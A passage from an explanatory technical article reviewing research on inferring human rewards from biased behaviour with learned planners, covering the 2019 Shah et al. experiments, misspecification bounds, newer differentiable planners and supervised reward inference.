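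So the loss probably comes from the program, not the Boltzmann rule itself. To imitate someone who never errs, the program has to keep increasing the rewards. They may soon be larger than any the network was trained on, and its predictions could then be poor.

The theorem also gives the observer more freedom than the 2019 program had. It allows a separate reward for every move from every cell, so some set of rewards always fits the policy exactly. The program could assign only one reward to each cell, so often no set of rewards would fit exactly and it had to compromise between cells. This could make the result worse or better than the theorem suggests. It could be better if a discounter goes the wrong way in a few cells near a small reward and the right way everywhere else, because the correct moves, being more numerous, may determine which cell gets the highest inferred reward.

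Skalse and Abate's second result is less favourable to assumed planners. None of the standard assumptions is safe if the observer uses the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Overconfidence and underconfidence are errors about transition probabilities, and hyperbolic discounting has no constant discount factor. They add that their test is all or nothing, so a slightly wrong discount factor fails it even though the inferred reward will presumably lead to similar plans.

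In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the size of the error and found that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that inference can be highly sensitive to a wrong model of behaviour. It adds that a correct Boltzmann assumption leaves little doubt about the reward, as long as the machine uses that reward in the environment where it was learned. The 2019 experiment scores each inferred reward on the grid it was inferred from, so it would not reveal errors that appear only when a machine uses the reward in a new environment.

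### What happens without an optimal start

Shah and colleagues also ran the optimal-start method with random initial weights in place of the optimal start, training the network and the rewards on the demonstrations straight away. The average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6% with joint training, and from 85.0% to −3.9% with alternating training. Shah told Filan that the impossibility result really does affect things.

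A score can be negative because some cells have negative rewards, and a machine with the wrong goal may walk into one and stay there. Shah explained that the positive and negative rewards in these grids were roughly symmetric, so a machine that maximised a randomly chosen reward function would earn about zero on average, which is roughly what these programs earned.

The programs seem to have found rewards unrelated to either the true rewards or their opposites. The sign-flipped planner fits the demonstrations as well as the true one, so if every run had found one of the two, about half would probably have found each, and the average would also have been near zero. But the runs that found the true planner would have scored around 80% and the others about as far below zero, so scores would have varied between runs by far more than the margins of 1 to 5 points that Shah and colleagues report.

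The paper does not explain why joint training got the same 2.6%, with the same margin of 3.7, for every demonstrator. With alternating training, the scores vary from −0.8% for the noisy overconfident demonstrator to −8.7% for the noisy sophisticated discounter. The paper gives the joint average a margin of 1.0, as if the twelve scores were independent. If they are one result repeated twelve times, the margin should be 3.7, and the score can't be distinguished from zero.

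### Predicting moves without knowing the reward

In a second test, Shah and colleagues moved the walls on each grid but left the rewards where they were. They then used the inferred rewards and the program's own planner to predict what the demonstrator would do on the altered grid. The table below gives the average over the twelve demonstrators for both tests.

| Method | Moves predicted | Percent of maximum reward |
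|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 58.8% | 67.0 |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 59.4% | 79.7 |
| Known-reward | 60.0% | 89.5 |
| Optimal-start, joint | 61.2% | 86.4 |
| No optimal start, alternating | 61.0% | −3.9 |
| No optimal start, joint | 69.1% | 2.6 |

The accuracies look low partly because several moves are often equally good. If the best cell is three rows up and three columns to the right, an optimal demonstrator can start by going up or right. If the demonstrator chooses at random, no program can predict the move more than half the time.

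Joint training from a random start predicted each of the twelve demonstrators' moves more accurately than any other method. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the next best method. Among the other methods, small differences in accuracy accompanied large differences in reward. For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, replacing the assumption of optimality with the correct assumption raised accuracy from 56.7% to 60.5% and the reward score from 8.5% to 90.7%.

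A program can predict well even when the rewards it infers are meaningless, because those rewards only have to make the network predict where the demonstrator will go. For example, a sign-flipped network would predict correctly, even after the walls moved, if the best cell of each grid had a low reward.

This makes the identical scores even harder to understand. The obvious explanation, that training hardly changed the rewards from their random starting values, is unlikely because the network predicted moves better than every other method. The same network served all 8,000 grids, and it could learn where the good cells were on a particular grid only from the rewards inferred for that grid. Perhaps training changed the rewards without changing the best plan, or perhaps there is an error in the code or the table. The scores for alternating training don't have this problem, so they are better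 evidence that the optimal start is necessary.

The gap between the two tests is a problem for anyone who wants to use these methods on real people. Shah and colleagues could measure the recovered reward because they had chosen the true rewards. With a real person, the observer can check only whether the program predicts the person's behaviour. Someone who compared the six methods by prediction alone would have picked joint training from a random start, but a machine that acted on the rewards inferred by that method would have earned almost no reward.

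## When does an exact model beat a learned planner?

Shah and colleagues also inferred rewards with an exact planner, which runs value iteration instead of the network. They concluded that the loss from planning with a network is much greater than the benefit of learning a person's biases. Their results support this for demonstrators who make no random errors, but contradict it for most who do.

### Soft value iteration

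The ordinary maximum passes the gradient only through the action that currently looks best. Soft value iteration avoids this by replacing the maximum with a function called log-sum-exp:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The sum is over the actions. If two actions are worth 5 and 2, the maximum is 5 and the log-sum-exp is 5.05. If both are worth 5, the log-sum-exp is 5.69. It never exceeds the maximum by more than the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 1.61 for five actions, so the excess matters less as the rewards grow. Multiplying Q by a large enough β inside the exponential and dividing the result by β brings the function arbitrarily close to the maximum.

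The derivative of V(s) with respect to the value of an action is that action's Boltzmann probability, so every action passes some gradient. The earlier bad guess in the corridor put a reward of 1 in cell 4 and zero elsewhere. With two iterations and β = 1, the planner assigns a 25% probability to moving right from cell 4. A small increase in the reward of cell 5 therefore raises the value of cell 4 by 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18 times that increase, so the program can start to correct the guess.

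The program then infers rewards as it would with a frozen network, but the planner needs no training because the formula already contains the true walls and transition probabilities.

### What the exact planner recovered

For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward and the known-reward method recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues report 86.2% for the optimal-start method in their text, but in their full results that figure is for alternating training. The figure for joint training, the standard version of the method, is 88.5%, so the text probably quotes the wrong column. Using 88.5% narrows the gap between the exact planner and the optimal-start method from 11.9 points to 9.6, which hardly affects the argument.

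The choice of demonstrator matters more. An optimal demonstrator has no bias to learn, and the exact planner describes them correctly, so this comparison measures the cost of using a network without giving learning any chance to help. Yet the paper's introduction claims that a network does worse than "an exact, perhaps slightly misspecified model of rationality". Testing that claim requires demonstrators whom the exact planner describes wrongly. The appendix has those scores:

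| Demonstrator | Exact, no noise | Known-reward, no noise | Exact, with noise | Known-reward, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 86.9 | 8.7 | 91.4 |
| Naive discounter | 96.1 | 91.1 | 47.7 | 98.5 |
| Sophisticated discounter | 96.7 | 91.8 | 48.0 | 98.8 |
| Myopic | 87.5 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 95.6 |
| Overconfident | 97.5 | 82.1 | 8.7 | 79.2 |
| Underconfident | 98.9 | 86.7 | 92.1 | 91.2 |
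| *Average* | 95.8 | 86.6 | 48.1 | 92.5 |

Without noise, the exact planner does better for all six demonstrators, although it is the wrong model for five of them. This is partly because the score depends mostly on finding the best cell, and most biased demonstrators still go there. The myopic demonstrator is the hardest because they ignore the best cell when it is far away, which under the exact model implies that they don't value it. Even the right model might not recover the full reward, because if two cells are so far apart that the demonstrator never considers both at once, the demonstrations may not show which they prefer.

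With noise, the exact planner does much worse for five of the six demonstrators, and its small lead for the underconfident one is about the size of the margin of error. Over all twelve, it averages 71.9%, compared with 89.5% for the known-reward method.

The score of 8.7% for the noisy optimal demonstrator is surprising because this demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule, and soft value iteration followed by the same rule with β = 1 would describe it almost perfectly. The network that assumed optimality scored 8.5% for this demonstrator, and its other scores with noise are also within six points of the exact planner's. Shah and colleagues therefore probably made their exact planner act almost optimally, to match the optimal demonstrator they had built it for, though they do not report a value of β.

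### The comparison that is missing

The network that assumed optimality averaged 86.6% without noise and 47.4% with it, and comparing the other two methods with this baseline separates the effect of exact planning from that of learning. The exact planner makes roughly the same assumption but plans without the network's errors, which added 9.2 points without noise and 0.7 with it. The known-reward method keeps the network but fits it to the demonstrator, which added nothing without noise and 45.1 points with it.

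Much of that 45.1 comes from learning that the demonstrator is noisy, as the comparison with the Boltzmann assumption showed. An engineer who knew about the noise would use an exact planner that also follows the Boltzmann rule, which Shah and colleagues did not test. The network that assumed the Boltzmann rule averaged 84.8% with noise. If exact planning added nine points there too, the result would be about 94%, slightly better than the known-reward method. This is a guess, since exact planning added almost nothing when the assumption about noise was wrong.

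They also did not test an exact planner with both the right noise and the right bias, which would show how much reward is lost to the network's errors. For noisy demonstrators, such a planner could beat the known-reward method by at most 7.5 points on average, and by less than 2 points for the two hyperbolic discounters, so planning with a network doesn't always lose ten points.

In the second test, predicting moves after the walls had changed, the networks predicted about 60% of moves correctly, but the exact planner predicted only 20% to 26%. Choosing at random among five actions would give 20%. Bad rewards can't explain the exact planner's low score, at least for the optimal demonstrator, because an optimal plan for the same rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum. Shah and colleagues do not discuss this. I suspect the program ran the exact planner incorrectly on the new maps, which is some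 reason to be careful with the exact planner's other scores too.

### How accurate does a planner have to be?

Any planner will be wrong to some extent, whether an engineer assumes it or a network learns it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the planner can cause a large error in the reward. They measured the planner's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's policy π and the policy m that the observer's model predicts:

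KL = Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / m(a | s)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. When the model is given the true reward, the divergence equals the cross-entropy loss minus its lowest possible value, so training the planner with the known-reward method reduces the divergence.

Their first, discouraging result is that an almost perfect model of a person can still lead to a very wrong inference about their reward. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low numbers (θ near 0) or high numbers (θ near 1) are more rewarding. The observer assumes the person follows the Boltzmann rule. The person does, except that when θ is below 0.001, they multiply the probability of numbers in a tiny interval around 1 by a billion. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, they still choose from it less than once in a million times, so the Boltzmann rule describes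 them almost perfectly. But if the observer sees a single choice, and it is 1, they infer that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0, which is almost the largest error possible.

Hong and colleagues prove that such an example exists for any assumed model and any set of observations, as long as the actions are continuous. Even when the divergence is arbitrarily small and the observed actions are the person's most likely ones, the squared error in the reward can exceed half of its largest possible value.

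They think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's oddities have to fall exactly on the observed actions, and the person in the example would almost never produce the observation that misleads the observer. The trick also fails when there are only a few possible actions. With five moves, the person's most common move has a probability of at least 20%, so a model with a small divergence must give that move a similar probability.

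### When the error stays bounded

The second result is more encouraging, but it needs two assumptions. One is that the correct model would identify the reward uniquely. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the loss, as a function of the reward parameters, curves upwards everywhere at least as steeply as a bowl with some curvature κ. On average over sets of observations, the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards is then at most:

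(2/κ) × KL

The KL divergence here is an average over the states the person visits. If the observer has plenty of data, the loss at the true reward exceeds the lowest possible loss by this divergence, so it exceeds the loss at the inferred reward by at most that much. The inferred reward has the lowest loss of any reward, so it is at the bottom of the bowl. Moving a distance d from the bottom raises the loss by at least κd²/2, so if the true reward is a distance d away, κd²/2 can't be more than the divergence.

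In the pit example, suppose the demonstrator has Boltzmann noise with β = 1, the true pit penalty is 10, and the detour's penalty is 1. The demonstrator believes the chance of slipping is 0.05, so they value the shortcut at −0.5 and take it 62% of the time. An observer who knows the true chance is 0.2, and assumes the demonstrator does too, would predict that they take it 27% of the time at the true penalty. The divergence between the actual and predicted choices is 0.27. The observer infers a pit penalty of 2.5, so the error is 7.5, which is within the bound of just over 8.

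A better model might put the demonstrator's belief at 0.06. At the true penalty, it predicts that they take the shortcut 60% of the time instead of 62%, a divergence of 0.0012. The observer still infers a pit penalty of 8.3, which is 17% too low. So a model can predict behaviour almost perfectly and still lead to a noticeably wrong reward. The bound on the *squared* reward error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the bound on the error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

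Log-concavity can fail in simple tasks. It requires that once raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a 3 × 3 grid where going up from the centre is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the person go up can't tell whether the parameter is below 4 or above 6.

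The bound doesn't directly cover the 2019 methods either. Adding the same amount to every cell's reward doesn't change the policy, so the loss is flat in that direction and κ is zero. An observer could avoid this by fixing one cell's reward, but κ would still be very small if the demonstrator's moves hardly depended on another cell's reward.

Hong and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the divergence that particular biases can cause. If someone is wrong about the transition probabilities, the divergence is at most 2AR/(1 − γ)² times the size of the mistake, where A is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. The size of the mistake is the sum of the differences between the believed and true probabilities, for the action where that sum is largest. With five actions, rewards of up to 10 and γ = 0.95, the multiplier is 40,000. The bound then allows a mistake of 0.01 to produce a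 divergence of up to 400, so it is almost uninformative for a grid like the ones Shah and colleagues used. A similar bound applies to someone who discounts the future too much.

### Tests with simulated and real people

In experiments, the errors were much less severe than these limits suggest. Hong and colleagues simulated people on 8 × 4 grids with a goal worth 3, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava that trapped anyone who entered it. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some people underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal and assumed the person was noisily optimal. Small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value on all three grids.

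The same result held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft or had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten real people and trained a network to imitate them. The people tended not to allow enough for gravity, so they crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The observer's model mixed a near-optimal policy with this imitation. The error in the inferred position fell as the imitation's share of the mixture rose.

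This is good evidence that a small model error need not ruin the inference, but the tests were easy in two ways. The observer had to infer only one number, compared with 196 cell rewards on a 14 × 14 grid. In the human test, the model also improved by moving directly towards the policy that stood in for the real people, so the error had to disappear at the end. An engineer improving a model of people cannot do this. Skalse and Abate later found that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors, so it is risky to rely on these results when the conditions may not hold.

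### Differentiable planners since the original network

Shah and colleagues expected their methods to improve as differentiable planners did. Engineers have since built planners that find routes far better than the original VIN does.

One improvement was already available in 2018, when Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues published *Value Propagation Networks*. They gave each cell its own number between 0 and 1 that controls how much value passes through it. A wall gets a number near 0, so the network no longer needs a large penalty to keep plans from crossing it. In their best version, MVProp, only positive rewards spread across the map. They trained it by reinforcement learning instead of on demonstrations. It reached the goal every time on maps of 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 cells, while a VIN trained the same way succeeded 63.6%, 15.6% and 4.0% of the time.

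However, MVProp would be a poor model of the demonstrator at the pit. It assumes that every move succeeds, so it cannot represent someone misjudging the chance of slipping. Its rewards must also lie between 0 and 1, so it can represent a pit only as something like a wall.

Ishida and Henriques also dealt with walls, by predicting which moves are possible in each cell. Their network, CALVIN, keeps a shared kernel for the results of moves. The kernel's weights are probabilities, so it could represent a demonstrator's overconfidence. But during training they also fit the kernel to the moves that actually happened in the demonstrations. If moves fail 20% of the time, this pulls the kernel's failure probability towards 0.2, whatever the demonstrator believes. An observer who wanted to learn the belief would have to leave this step out, but Ishida and Henriques found that they needed it when the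 network also had to plan which way a robot faces.

In *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022) reduced the memory that deep planners use. An ordinary VIN has to store the result of every iteration to compute the gradient. Their method runs the iterations until the values settle, then computes the gradient from the Bellman equation. For example, the value of staying in cell 5 of the corridor forever satisfies V = r + 0.9V. If r rises by 1, V must rise by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which the program can calculate without retracing any iterations.

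The method helped only some network designs. ConvGPPN, which replaces the maximum with a more flexible recurrent unit, ran out of memory on 75 × 75 maps with the ordinary gradient but found the goal almost every time with the new one. The plain VIN had no meaningful success on these maps with either gradient. The method also assumes that planning continues until the values settle, so it can't represent a myopic demonstrator as someone who stops planning after three iterations.

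The deepest of these networks is the DT-VIN, from *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*. A small convolutional layer uses the map to compute a separate kernel for each cell. To train so many layers, the method also applies the loss to intermediate layers that are deep enough for information to travel the length of the demonstrated path. With 5,000 layers, the DT-VIN solved mazes that needed up to 1,800 steps. The original VIN never solved a 35 × 35 maze when the route was longer than 60 steps.

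The table compares each design with a VIN on the same task. The CALVIN rows use a version of the loss that gives more weight to steps near the goal.

| Planner | Task | VIN | New planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVProp (2018) | 64 × 64 grids | 4.0% | 100% |
| CALVIN (2021) | 15 × 15 mazes, whole map visible | 77.5% | 99.7% |
| CALVIN (2021) | 15 × 15 mazes, explored along the way | 1.7% | 92.2% |
| ConvGPPN with implicit gradient (2022) | Two-jointed robot arm, 36 × 36 map | 74.8% | 93.6% |
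| DT-VIN (2024) | 100 × 100 mazes | Below 40% | About 100% |

The gains were smaller on real images. Ishida and Henriques tested CALVIN and the VIN on photographs that a robot had taken in buildings that were not in the training data. CALVIN found the target 47.6% of the time and the VIN 45.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

None of these experiments tested a planner on biased demonstrators or used it to recover a known reward. The networks learned from shortest paths or from their own trial and error, and the researchers scored them by whether they reached a goal. A network can reach the goal every time and still miscalculate the values that reward inference depends on, as Shah found when he set his network's weights by hand.

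Some of the new designs could still help with learning biases. The 2019 network used the same distorted chance of slipping on every map. The DT-VIN computes its kernel from the map. If the map included the true chance of slipping on each path, the network could in principle learn that someone always believes a quarter of the true figure. That flexibility would also give it more ways to explain a preference as a bias. Running a DT-VIN on the twelve demonstrators from 2019 would show which effect is larger, and whether a better planner closes the nine-point gap that the exact planner exposed.

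## How much data does it take, and is the planner needed at all?

A better network is one way to close that gap. More data might be another, although the 2019 programs already had a lot. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 full policies, each covering all 98 to 196 open cells of its grid, for a total of between 784,000 and 1,568,000 cells.

The known-reward method also needed the true rewards of 7,000 grids. The optimal-start method instead needed 7,000 simulated policies, which bring its total to between 1.5 and 2.9 million cells. The simulated policies take only computer time, but the person would have to supply the other 8,000. If they took one second per cell to say where they would go next, this would take between 218 and 436 hours.

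Even that would not be enough for a person who makes random errors, because a full policy includes the exact probability of each action. If someone moves right 73% of the time in one cell, an observer would have to see about 80 of their choices there to estimate that probability with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Recorded behaviour usually comes as paths, which contain much less information. A demonstrator who starts at the centre of an empty grid is at most 14 moves from any cell, so if they take a shortest route and nothing goes wrong, their path covers at most 15 of the 196 cells. At that rate, 8,000 paths would cover at most 120,000 cells, with one action in each instead of a set of probabilities. They would also contain little information about cells the demonstrator avoids, such as those next to a large penalty.

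Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrations throughout and tested only full policies. Their experiments therefore don't show whether 800 would have worked nearly as well, or whether 80,000 would have let the network match the exact planner. They acknowledge that datasets this large would be hard to collect from people.

### Going straight from behaviour to reward

The known-reward method learns how rewards lead to behaviour, then searches for the reward that would lead to each new piece of behaviour. With the same data, a program could learn to predict the reward directly from behaviour and skip the search. Schwarzer and colleagues call this supervised reward inference (SRI). They released the work in February 2025 and published a revised version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

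The pit example shows why this can work. Suppose an observer has watched the demonstrator at many pits with known penalties and noted how bad the detour must be before the demonstrator takes the shortcut. The demonstrator switches at 0.5 when the pit's penalty is 10, at 1 when it is 20, and at 1.5 when it is 30, so the pit's penalty is always 20 times the switching point. The observer can use this rule at a new pit without knowing that the demonstrator believes the chance of slipping is 0.05, or even that the demonstrator has beliefs about slipping.

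The same procedure would work for an overcautious person who believes the chance is 0.4, though the multiplier would be 2.5. It would also work for behaviour that isn't an attempt to earn the reward, such as when someone points at the cup they want. Pointing doesn't get them the cup, but a program can learn what pointing indicates from enough examples, each paired with the object the person wanted.

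SRI uses two networks and trains them together to minimise the average of:

[g(s, f(τ)) − r(s)]²

Here τ is the behaviour observed in one task, usually a set of paths. The first network, f, condenses this behaviour into a list of numbers that describes the task. The second, g, uses that list to predict the reward of a state s. The program averages the squared error between the prediction and the true reward r(s) over many tasks and states. The general definition allows other measures of error.

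The split between f and g saves computation because f runs once per task and only the small network g runs for each new state. The paths can be plain sequences of observations, without actions. The states with known rewards don't have to lie on those paths. It's often better if they don't, because a machine that pursues the inferred reward may go to places the demonstrator never visited, and the labels should cover those places too.

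### What the network learns with unlimited data

The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the penalties that fit the behaviour, weighted by how common they were in the training data. The demonstrator who takes the shortcut when the penalty for the detour is 1, but goes round when it is 0.4, must, given their belief, assign the pit a penalty between 8 and 20. If the training penalties were spread evenly between 0 and 40, the best prediction is the midpoint, 14. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 12, it is 10, because only penalties between 8 and 12 would fit. The known-reward method doesn't average, and could return any penalty between 8 and 20, depending on where its search ends.

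Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI's inferred rewards converge to this average, which Bayesians call the posterior mean, as the number of training tasks grows. They also prove that a machine that plans for the posterior mean earns as much reward, on average, as any machine could with the same information. This is because expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards of individual states. In the pit example, the expected penalty for taking the shortcut is 0.2 × c, so its average over the plausible values of c depends only on the average of c.

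The last step of the proof bounds the loss from an imperfect network. If every inferred reward is within δ of the posterior mean, a machine that plans for the inferred rewards loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, an error of 0.1 in each state causes a loss of at most 4.

This guarantee, asymptotic Bayes-optimality, requires compact sets of states and actions, bounded total reward, and reward that varies continuously between states. The networks must share a limit on how abruptly their predictions can change, and one of them must compute the posterior mean exactly. Training must reach the lowest possible error. The training tasks must come from the same distribution as the tasks where the program will later infer rewards, and the labelled states must cover everything the machine could reach.

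Some of these conditions are easy to meet on a grid, where every reward function is continuous. But continuity fails in one of Schwarzer and colleagues' robot tasks, where the reward jumps at the moment of success. Nobody can verify that a large network has been trained to the lowest possible error. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so an engineer can't use it to work out how many tasks to collect.

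The condition on the training tasks matters most in practice. It requires the people in the training data to behave like the person whose wishes the program will infer. The data may mix several kinds of people, but the program then averages over them. Suppose half the people in the data believe the chance of slipping is 0.05, the other half know it is 0.2, and the pit penalties are again spread evenly between 0 and 40. A new person who switches at 1 has either the false belief and a pit penalty of 20, or the true belief and a pit penalty of 5. The first is four times as likely, because people with the false belief all switch between 0 and 2, while the others are spread between 0 and 8. The best prediction is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17, which is wrong for both kinds of person.

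A Bayes-optimal answer can still be bad if the behaviour is ambiguous. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice's two possible rewards are negatives of each other. If the training data made both equally likely, the posterior mean would be zero. Like the known-reward method, SRI avoids their impossibility theorem by assuming that some rewards are known.

### The 2019 benchmark without a planner

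Schwarzer and colleagues re-ran the 2019 experiment with the original planner code, added SRI, and ran 30 trials instead of ten. Each trial had 5,000 grids for training and 2,000 for validation, all with known rewards, and another 1,000 whose rewards the programs had to infer. These grid counts were the same as in 2019, and the programs with an assumed planner again inferred rewards for 8,000 grids.

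The benchmark supplies full policies, so SRI needed a different network. For each cell, the input gives the demonstrator's five action probabilities, the cell's coordinates and whether it contains a wall. A U-Net, a design from medical image analysis, turns this input into a map with one reward per cell. It shrinks the input twice, processes the small version, then enlarges it and adds back detail from the earlier layers. If each step halves the width, as is usual, the smallest map is 4 × 4 and a kernel three cells wide spans three quarters of its width, so a few layers are enough to connect opposite corners of the grid.

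SRI came close to the maximum score for every class of demonstrator. It had the highest average and matched or beat the known-reward method in all twelve cases. Schwarzer and colleagues show the individual scores only as bars in a chart. In 2019, the known-reward method averaged 89.5%, so a method that scores close to 100% would gain about ten points. It would gain most on the noisy overconfident demonstrator, where the known-reward method scored 79.2%, and almost nothing on the two noisy discounters, where that method already scored above 98%.

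This result helps to explain the losses in the original experiment. If SRI recovers almost all the reward from the same kind of data, then the biased demonstrators' policies contained most of the information about their rewards, and the known-reward method failed to extract it. Without this result, the low scores could have meant that the policies lacked that information. This was plausible for the myopic demonstrator, since even the exact planner recovered only 87.5% of the reward from them.

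Schwarzer and colleagues conjecture that the planner was the bottleneck, since errors in fitting the VIN and errors in searching through it both affect the inferred reward. This is plausible, given how badly VINs can plan.

Some of SRI's advantage may also come from learning what reward maps usually look like. Every grid has seven cells with a reward and zero everywhere else, and a network trained on 5,000 reward maps can learn this pattern. The known-reward method trains its planner on the same maps but doesn't use the pattern when it infers new rewards. It adjusts each cell separately, with no penalty for putting rewards in empty cells, so it can compensate for a planning error by adding a false reward. An engineer could add the same information to a method with a learned planner, but neither paper tests this.

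The re-run also leaves out the exact planner, which averaged 95.8% on the noiseless demonstrators in 2019, so it's unclear whether SRI would beat that by much. SRI trained on 5,000 grids every time, so the re-run doesn't show how it would do with less data.

A planner ought to help more when the dataset is smaller. The repeated part of the VIN that Tamar and colleagues designed has only 180 weights, because the structure of value iteration is built in and less has to be learned. The U-Net has to learn the whole relation between policies and rewards from examples, and on a standard layout it would have several hundred thousand weights. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that 5,000 examples may already be enough for general-purpose learning to outperform a network with planning built in. With 50 examples, the planning network might well do better, but nobody has run that comparison on these grids.

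### Data sizes on a simulated robot arm

Schwarzer and colleagues did vary the amount of data in a different setting, Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In one task the arm has to reach a position, and in the other it has to pick up an object and put it somewhere. They could not use the known-reward method there because it requires a full policy on a grid.

The demonstrations were deliberately unhelpful. The arm drew circles around the mirror image of the goal, on the opposite side of the workspace, and could not always complete the circle. The program received ten such demonstrations per task. A robot then learned to maximise the inferred reward, and its score measured how close it stayed to the true goal, from 0 at the starting distance to 1 at the goal. Robots trained on the true reward scored 0.96 for reaching and 0.90 for picking and placing.

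| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reach | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The standard errors are at most 0.02 for reaching but up to 0.09 for picking and placing, so the drop from 0.77 to 0.71 may be due to chance.

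For reaching, adding tasks helped more than adding labels. Spreading 128,000 labels over 1,280 tasks gave 0.86, while 800,000 labels on 80 tasks gave 0.81. This agrees with the convergence proof, which requires the number of tasks to grow but lets the number of labelled states per task stay fixed. An extra task gives the program a new pairing of behaviour and goal to learn from, while an extra label adds only a little information about a goal it already has examples of.

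Schwarzer and colleagues think simple tasks may need so little data that people could collect it by hand. The demonstrations look manageable, since ten for each of 80 tasks makes 800. The labels would be harder to collect, because 1,000 per task, the number that gave 0.79, makes 80,000, and a person spending ten seconds on each would need 222 hours. In the experiments, the simulator computed the labels.

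A variant called supervised goal inference needs far fewer labels. Its network predicts the position of the goal instead of the reward, so each task needs only one label. With 80 tasks it scored 0.93 for reaching, the same as SRI with 12.8 million reward labels, and 0.76 for picking and placing. A small error in a predicted position sends the arm slightly off target, whereas a small error in a reward function can create a false peak somewhere else, and a robot that maximises the reward may go there. But this variant works only if the engineer already knows that a position describes everything the person wants. In these experiments it also relied on a scripted controller that could move the arm to any given goal.

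SRI's main failure was false peaks, which appeared when the labelled states left out places that the robot later explored. Programs that imitate a demonstrator can avoid this by staying near the demonstrations, but SRI can't, because the demonstrations may be in the wrong place. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest labelling the states that the robot visits as it learns, which would require even more labels. The problem didn't arise in the 2019 grids because every cell of every training grid came with its true reward.

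SRI also worked on the pointing example. In the pick-and-place demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal, without touching the object. SRI was trained on 1,280 tasks with 100 gestures each and scored 0.82 (standard error 0.05), compared with 0.90 for the true reward. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator or assume they are close to optimal scored zero or slightly less. As one would expect, their assumption fails on gestures. But these methods had no examples with known rewards, so their scores are little evidence of how SRI compares with a learned planner.

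### What a planner could still offer

The clearest advantage of a planner is that it can work without known rewards, as the optimal-start method does. SRI needs known rewards for training. An engineer could train it on simulated people instead, but would have to decide how those people plan, which again means assuming a planner.

When rewards are known, the two approaches depend on the same assumption about people. Suppose both approaches learn from people who believe the chance of slipping is 0.05, and are then applied to someone who correctly believes it is 0.2. At a pit with a penalty of 10, this person switches at 2. SRI multiplies this by 20 and infers a penalty of 40. The frozen planner searches for the penalty at which someone with a belief of 0.05 would switch at 2, and also finds 40.

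A planner might do better than SRI with rewards outside the range of the training data. If the training pits all had penalties below 20, a planner that had learned the belief of 0.05 could still be used to infer that someone who switches at 2 faces a penalty of 40. SRI's ideal answer is an average of penalties that occur in training, so it could never exceed 20. This advantage depends on the planner learning something close to the real rule, and a VIN may not extrapolate this well. The 2019 experiment and the re-run both drew their training and test grids from the same source, so neither tested it.

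Transfer to new environments is a more common argument for planners. Both methods already handle new arrangements of walls, since every test grid was new. Both also produce a reward function, so a machine could plan for it again if the environment changed. Schwarzer and colleagues give this as a reason to infer rewards instead of policies, but they do not test it. Both methods would have more difficulty if the chance of slipping changed, because SRI would apply a rule learned under the old chance and the 2019 network stored that chance in its kernel.

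Shah and colleagues ran the only transfer test of the learned planner by moving the walls. In that test, the known-reward method predicted moves barely better than the assumed planners did.

That test does show the learned planner predicting what a person will do next, which SRI can't do. A self-driving car needs to know where a pedestrian will walk as well as where they want to go. Prediction also gives the observer a partial check. If no reward makes the learned planner's predictions match a new person's moves, that person probably plans differently from the people it was trained on. SRI returns a reward for any behaviour, so it gives no such warning. A good match proves little, though, as the runs without an optimal start showed.

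Neither approach has been tried on people at this scale. Shah and colleagues simulated all their demonstrators, and Schwarzer and colleagues scripted theirs. Hong and colleagues recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, but used the recordings to test an assumed model with one unknown number.

People could supply demonstrations for tasks with stated rewards, such as games with a score, if they really tried to maximise the score. For everyday behaviour, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest asking other people to label what someone wanted, or estimating it from that person's speech or facial expressions. Those labels would reflect the labellers' own ideas about which actions were mistakes. If the labellers shared the false belief about slipping, they would consider it sensible to take the shortcut past the pit, and SRI would learn to treat it as sensible too.

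## What lies between a fixed bias model and a freely learned planner?

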